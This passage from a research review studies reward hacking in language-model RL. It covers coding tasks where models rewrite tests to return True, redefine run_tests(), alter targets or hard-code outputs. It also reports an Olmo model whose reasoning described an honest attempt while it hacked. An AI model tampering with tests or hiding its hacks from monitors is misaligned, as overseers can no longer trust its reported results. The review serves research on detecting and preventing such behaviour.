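The proxy reward rose under all methods. For most baselines, the gold reward rose at first and then fell. Under BSPO, both rewards kept rising with all three proxies, and BSPO reached the highest gold reward with each. With the 2.7-billion-parameter proxy, BSPO also had the highest win rate against the starting policy, ahead of the KL penalty and both ensembles.

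The number of unsupported tokens per response rose sharply in the traditional methods when overoptimization set in, but stayed low throughout training with BSPO. One would expect this if unfamiliar text caused the decline, although something else could have caused both the decline and the rise in unsupported tokens.

Dai and colleagues then checked whether the proxy is less accurate on unsupported text. They paired responses from three PPO runs with the starting policy's responses to the same prompts, and checked whether the proxy and the gold model scored the same response in each pair higher. Averaged over the three runs, the two models agreed on 74% of pairs with supported responses and 60% of pairs with unsupported ones.

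This supports extrapolation error as a cause, but selection could explain some of the difference. Unsupported responses became more common as training went on, when PPO had already selected for high proxy rewards. If the proxy scores nearly all late responses above the starting policy's, its accuracy on them is the share that really are better, which falls during overoptimization whatever the cause. Comparing supported and unsupported responses with the same proxy reward would be a better test.

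In another experiment, GPT-4o judged the answers in place of a gold reward model, and the proxy was a 7-billion-parameter reward model. The table shows win rates against the starting policy.

| Method | After 79 training steps | After 158 training steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| Lowest score from an ensemble | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

BSPO was the only method that kept improving. In a direct comparison after 158 steps, it beat the ensemble method 57% of the time and PPO 63% of the time. This experiment had no KL-penalty baseline.

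### Tuning, lost reward and the remaining errors

A strong enough KL penalty can always prevent overoptimization, so comparing BSPO with a KL baseline is fair only if the baseline's penalty is well chosen. Dai and colleagues tested KL penalties of several strengths. With these penalties, gold reward rose reliably only near the starting policy, while with BSPO it didn't decline at larger KL divergences. BSPO's advantage therefore probably doesn't come from one badly chosen coefficient. However, BSPO's published algorithm also includes a KL penalty, which may account for some of its stability.

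BSPO did not visibly lower gold reward compared with the baselines, and support thresholds between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴ worked about equally well. Gold reward improved more slowly at a stricter threshold of 10⁻³, perhaps because BSPO then treated some ordinary tokens as unsupported. It also improved more slowly at 10⁻⁷, where BSPO may have treated some unfamiliar tokens as supported. A policy confined to the data may also miss good responses that no annotator has seen, but the experiments did not measure the best gold reward that an unrestricted policy could reach.

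DPO confines training to recorded responses in a different way, and it appears to have sacrificed more performance. It beat the starting policy in 66% of comparisons but beat BSPO in only 26%. Dai and colleagues attribute BSPO's advantage to online RL's ability to explore new responses.

BSPO doesn't correct the proxy's mistakes on familiar text. The proxy still disagreed with the gold model on about a quarter of the supported pairs, which left many errors for optimization to exploit. When Dai and colleagues added noise to 15% of the proxy's training labels, every method ended with a lower gold reward, but BSPO's gold reward still didn't decline during training. In this setting, ordinary errors seem to have reduced the gains from optimization without reversing them, as the theory predicts for independent noise without extreme values. A longer run or a systematic bias in the labels could have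 produced a decline even among supported responses.

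## Coding tasks in which the model can already produce the hack

BSPO keeps a policy close to the text that its reward model learned from. Coding models often train without a reward model. They use RL with verifiable rewards, in which a program runs the model's code against tests and gives a fixed reward if the tests pass. This program isn't learned from data, so it has no extrapolation error, and any loophole in it is open from the first training step. Experiments with such rewards reveal little about how learned rewards fail, but they can show what happens when the starting policy already produces a hack sometimes.

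### Passing tests without solving the problem

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom) describes coding environments with three loopholes. A model's code could make every comparison return "equal", exit with a success code before the tests ran, or change the recorded test result to "passed". Other common hacks are replacing the test function and hard-coding the expected outputs.

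Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each problem the model writes a group of answers, often 8 or 16, and GRPO reinforces each one in proportion to its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group)

A passing answer has an advantage of 2.6 if it is the only one of eight to pass, but only 0.4 if seven pass. If all eight pass or all fail, the model learns nothing from that group. A hack on a problem the model can't solve therefore has a particularly strong effect, because it is often the only answer in its group to earn the reward.

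### Hacks that enter through fine-tuning data

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task in which the true reward is easy to compute. The model must write an arithmetic expression that equals a target and uses each of the given numbers exactly once. It receives two Python files, one for its solution and one containing the test, and returns both. The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test passes. The true reward, which training never uses, is 1 if the expression solves the original problem. An answer counts as a hack if it earns the proxy reward but not the true one.

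In one example the model had to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. After several failed attempts it computed 96 + 83 + 6 − 10 = 175 and changed the target to 175. Another model rewrote the test so that it always returned True.

Khalifa and colleagues first ran RL directly on eight open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Two learned to hack, and the other six got better at the actual task. They then added a common step before RL, fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions. They collected 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these were hacks, though o4-mini hadn't been prompted to cheat. Filtering by test result couldn't remove them, just as a quantilizer can't remove a trick that earns high scores.

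The fine-tuned models still hacked almost never when RL began. The table shows how much they hacked after RL.

| Model | RL alone | Fine-tuning, then RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 61% | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Did not learn to hack | 96% |
| Qwen3-8B | Did not learn to hack | Over 96% |
| Qwen3-4B | Did not learn to hack | Below 20% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Did not learn to hack | Below 20% |
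| Llama-3.1-8B | Did not learn to hack | Near zero |

Qwen2.5-Coder-7B was the other model that hacked after RL alone. As hacking spread, the true reward stopped rising in some models and fell in others, so hacks partly replaced real solutions.

The demonstrations may also have influenced which hack the models learned. Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen o4-mini's hacks, almost always changed the test, while Qwen2.5-3B, which had not, always changed the target. Since these are different models, the comparison isn't conclusive.

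Khalifa and colleagues also fine-tuned three small models on sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. Higher shares led all three models to hack earlier. Llama-3.2-3B ended up hacking about 80% of the time at every share, although it had stayed below 20% with the larger dataset. The 5% set contained only 100 hacks, compared with about 190 in the larger dataset, so the share of hacks seems to matter more than the number.

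RL on this one task also increased hacking elsewhere. The models were tested on HumanEval programming problems, where they saw only a few of the tests for their code. Of the solutions that passed those visible tests, a GPT-5-nano monitor classified 4% as hacks for the original Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and 41% after fine-tuning and RL. For Qwen3-8B, the share rose from 3% after fine-tuning to 17% after RL. Most of these hacks hard-coded answers to the visible tests, a method the arithmetic task had not taught. The monitor's agreement with human annotators was only moderate to substantial, so the exact rates are uncertain.

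### Filtering the data and penalizing hacks

Khalifa and colleagues then removed every hack from the fine-tuning data and repeated the same RL on Qwen2.5-7B. Hacking stayed near zero throughout, and the true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of any method they tried. This is strong evidence that the demonstrations caused this model's hacking, but it doesn't show that clean data protects every model. Qwen2.5-7B hadn't hacked after RL alone either, while two other models had, without seeing any demonstrations.

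Reward penalties were the best remedy during RL. A hack earned 1 − p instead of 1, with p set to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. All three penalties brought hacking below 20%, with larger ones working better, and the true reward recovered and kept improving. On HumanEval, penalties reduced the hacking rate from 38% to as little as 15%. Instructions not to tamper with the test suppressed hacking faster than penalties did but damaged performance. The stricter version drove the true reward to zero, and the milder one left it near 0.4.

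Even with p = 0.75, a hack earns more than a failed answer. In a group that contains only hacks and failures, GRPO cancels the penalty, because dividing by the standard deviation restores the original advantages. These penalties therefore have an effect only in groups that also contain real solutions. A penalty that made hacks earn less than failures would not have this weakness.

Filtering requires the developer to check every demonstration reliably, but only once, while a penalty requires them to detect hacks throughout RL. Detection is easy in Countdown-Code because every hack changes a file, and a simple comparison can find the change.

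*Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2025) uses an environment in which hacks are harder to detect. Qwen3-4B was trained on LeetCode problems and told in the prompt that a function called run_tests() would evaluate its solution. The model could hack by defining its own run_tests(), which replaced the real one. Penalizing detected hacks kept hacking near zero when the detector was perfect, but in one run with a detector that was right 90% of the time, hacking still emerged. A wrong answer earned 0.5 points for its format, the same as a detected hack, while an undetected hack earned 3.5. A hack therefore earned 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 points on average, more than an honest wrong answer.

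### A KL penalty in the same environment

Before RL, Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers in this environment, close to the 0.1% in the first section's example. After RL, it hacked in 79%. With 256 answers per training step, the starting rate is about one attempt every four steps, which was enough for hacking to become dominant within 80 to 100 steps.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, used the same loophole to compare a KL penalty with their own method, persona-preserving regularization (PPR). They trained Qwen3-4B under a system prompt (an instruction placed before the user's message) that describes the model as a programmer. The ordinary KL penalty applies to the model's answers under that prompt, while PPR penalizes changes in its answers without a system prompt. Both penalties had a coefficient of 0.05.

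The researchers also tested inoculation prompting, in which they ask the model to hack during training and drop the request afterward. The table shows their results averaged over four system prompts, including one that forbids hacking.

| Training | Accuracy | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 0% |
| RL without a penalty | 44.0% | 50% |
| RL with a KL penalty | 40.3% | 0% |
| RL with inoculation prompting | 39.1% | 38% |
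| RL with PPR | 44.2% | 0.05% |

The KL penalty eliminated hacking but also most of the benefit of training. Accuracy stayed within 3 percentage points of the untrained model under every prompt. PPR suppressed hacking just as well and kept the full benefit. Zhao and colleagues suggest that PPR makes the model less likely to try the hack in any context, so RL has fewer chances to reinforce it. They did not test this explanation directly.

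The gain is small, at about 4.5 points, while accuracy under a single prompt varied between runs with a standard deviation of up to 6.3 points. The researchers also report only one strength of KL penalty, and a weaker penalty might have kept more of the gain.

Other experiments suggest that a much weaker KL penalty wouldn't prevent hacking. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained the same model with the same loophole, usually with a KL coefficient of 0.001, and hacking still became dominant in many runs. Golechha and colleagues tried coefficients of 0, 0.005 and 0.02 on four other models. Their prompts described the hacks and asked the models not to use them, yet each model learned to hack with most of these coefficients. With a coefficient of 0.02, a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model often hacked while its written reasoning described an honest attempt. A moderate KL penalty may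 therefore make hacks harder to notice without preventing them.

A KL penalty does not distinguish hacks from correct solutions. Both earn the same reward, so at the exact optimum of the penalized objective, both become more likely by the same factor. If the starting model solves a problem 20% of the time and hacks it 0.1% of the time, correct solutions remain 200 times as common as hacks, however strong the penalty is. By this reasoning, hacks should outnumber correct solutions only on problems that the model almost never solves.

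Actual training uses one network for all problems, which may explain why hacking spreads much further. The same fake test function works on every problem, while a correct solution works on only one. A hack learned on problems the model can't solve can then replace correct solutions on problems it can solve. Deng and colleagues built a simulator that includes such effects between problems. After fitting it to ten runs of a smaller model, they predicted the median step at which hacking would reach 50% of answers in eight new setups, with an average error of 11%.

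### Whether RL goes beyond the starting model

If RL only made existing behavior more common, developers could look for future hacks by sampling the starting model. Researchers disagree about whether this is all RL does. They usually test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with RL-trained versions on math benchmarks, giving each model k attempts per problem. The trained models did better at small k, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. The following invented example shows how this can happen.

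| | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on problem A | 50% | 95% |
| Success rate on problem B | 2% | 0% |
| Average pass@1 | 26% | 47.5% |
| Average pass@200 | 99% | 50% |

RL has made the model more reliable on A but removed its rare successes on B. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes such losses to problems like B, which the base model solves only occasionally.

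*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) disputes the conclusion that all correct reasoning is already present in the base model, and argues that RL encourages correct reasoning. Others, including the developers of ProRL, a method that trains for much longer than usual, argue that RL can considerably expand a model's abilities in areas where the base model had little training. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) reviews both positions and finds that current methods mostly preserve what the base model could solve. On two benchmarks, the model solved new problems partway through training but could solve fewer problems at the end than at the start.

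*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that ordinary RL gives a model nothing to learn from when all its answers to a problem fail, because none earns a reward. As its title indicates, the paper argues that a curriculum (a planned sequence of tasks) can overcome this.

The same obstacle applies to hacks, but it is probably smaller. A hard math problem may need a long chain of unlikely steps, while a fake test function takes a few lines and works on every problem. RL can also approach a hack through related behavior. In one of Wong and colleagues' experiments, a perfect detector removed every successful hack from the training updates, and hacking still rose to 0.9%. The detector allowed correct solutions that also defined a test function, and the model had written these increasingly often. So even if there is a limit on what RL can discover,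 a model could still come to hack more often than it originally did, including with hacks that never earned a reward during training.

### How often models hack before training

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes RL on writing tasks with a hidden reward for using a particular word. One such word, "Tuesday", appeared in 0.16% of a small model's stories about an ancient forest before training and in 47.7% after 100 steps.

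In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) used language models to judge math answers. Such judges sometimes accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as correct. Only 19 of the starting model's 174,760 answers used any of 14 known types of hack. The next table converts these rates into expected hacks per training step at the start of RL.

| Task | Rate before RL | Hacks per step | After RL |
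|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing the test function | 0.09% | 0.23 | 79% after 200 steps |
| Using the word "Tuesday" | 0.16% | 0.20 | 48% after 100 steps |
| Fooling a math judge | 0.01% | 0.03 | No hacking within 300 steps |

Even "Tuesday" came up about once every five steps, so the evidence is too weak to support Prime Intellect's conclusion that no hack is too rare for RL to amplify. Lyu and colleagues' result suggests that rarer hacks can stay dormant for a whole run, although their model, tasks and training settings differed from those in the other experiments. A longer run or more answers per step would give these hacks more chances to appear.

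To study hacks that their model seldom produced, Lyu and colleagues added them to its fine-tuning data at different rates. Hacking then took over in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems and in none on easy ones. In all 12, the first hack to spread was the one with the highest value of

(how often the model produces it) × (how often the judge accepts it)

The hack the judge accepted most often spread first in only six of these runs, and the hack the model produced most often spread first in only two. The starting distribution and the errors in the reward therefore both matter, and either one alone is a poor predictor of which hack will spread first.

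The starting rate doesn't determine how soon a hack takes over. Across 325 coding runs, Deng and colleagues found that some models that hacked more at the start took longer to reach a 50% hacking rate. More answers per problem could make the hack take over sooner. Four problem orderings chosen with the help of the simulator delayed the takeover by 97% on average, compared with four simpler orderings.

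Some models don't readily learn to hack even when hacks are available. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to hack coding problems very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks. Golechha and colleagues taught Olmo and GPT-OSS models about hacks through synthetic documents, then ran RL without mentioning hacks in the prompt. Only the Olmo models learned to hack.

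Developers who want to check a model for hacks before RL need very large samples. If 10,000 answers contain no hack, the true rate could still be 0.03%. At that rate, a run with 76,800 answers, the size of Lyu and colleagues' runs, would produce about 23 hacks even if RL never made them more common.

EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* describes an attempt to estimate such rates with fewer samples. The researchers started GPT-OSS-20b's reasoning with text that led toward a hack, then corrected for how unlikely the model was to write that text itself. Early in fine-tuning on hacks, the estimate was about 100,000 times too low. The method estimated the rate of deliberate hacks, but most early hacks were accidental and contained no reasoning about cheating.
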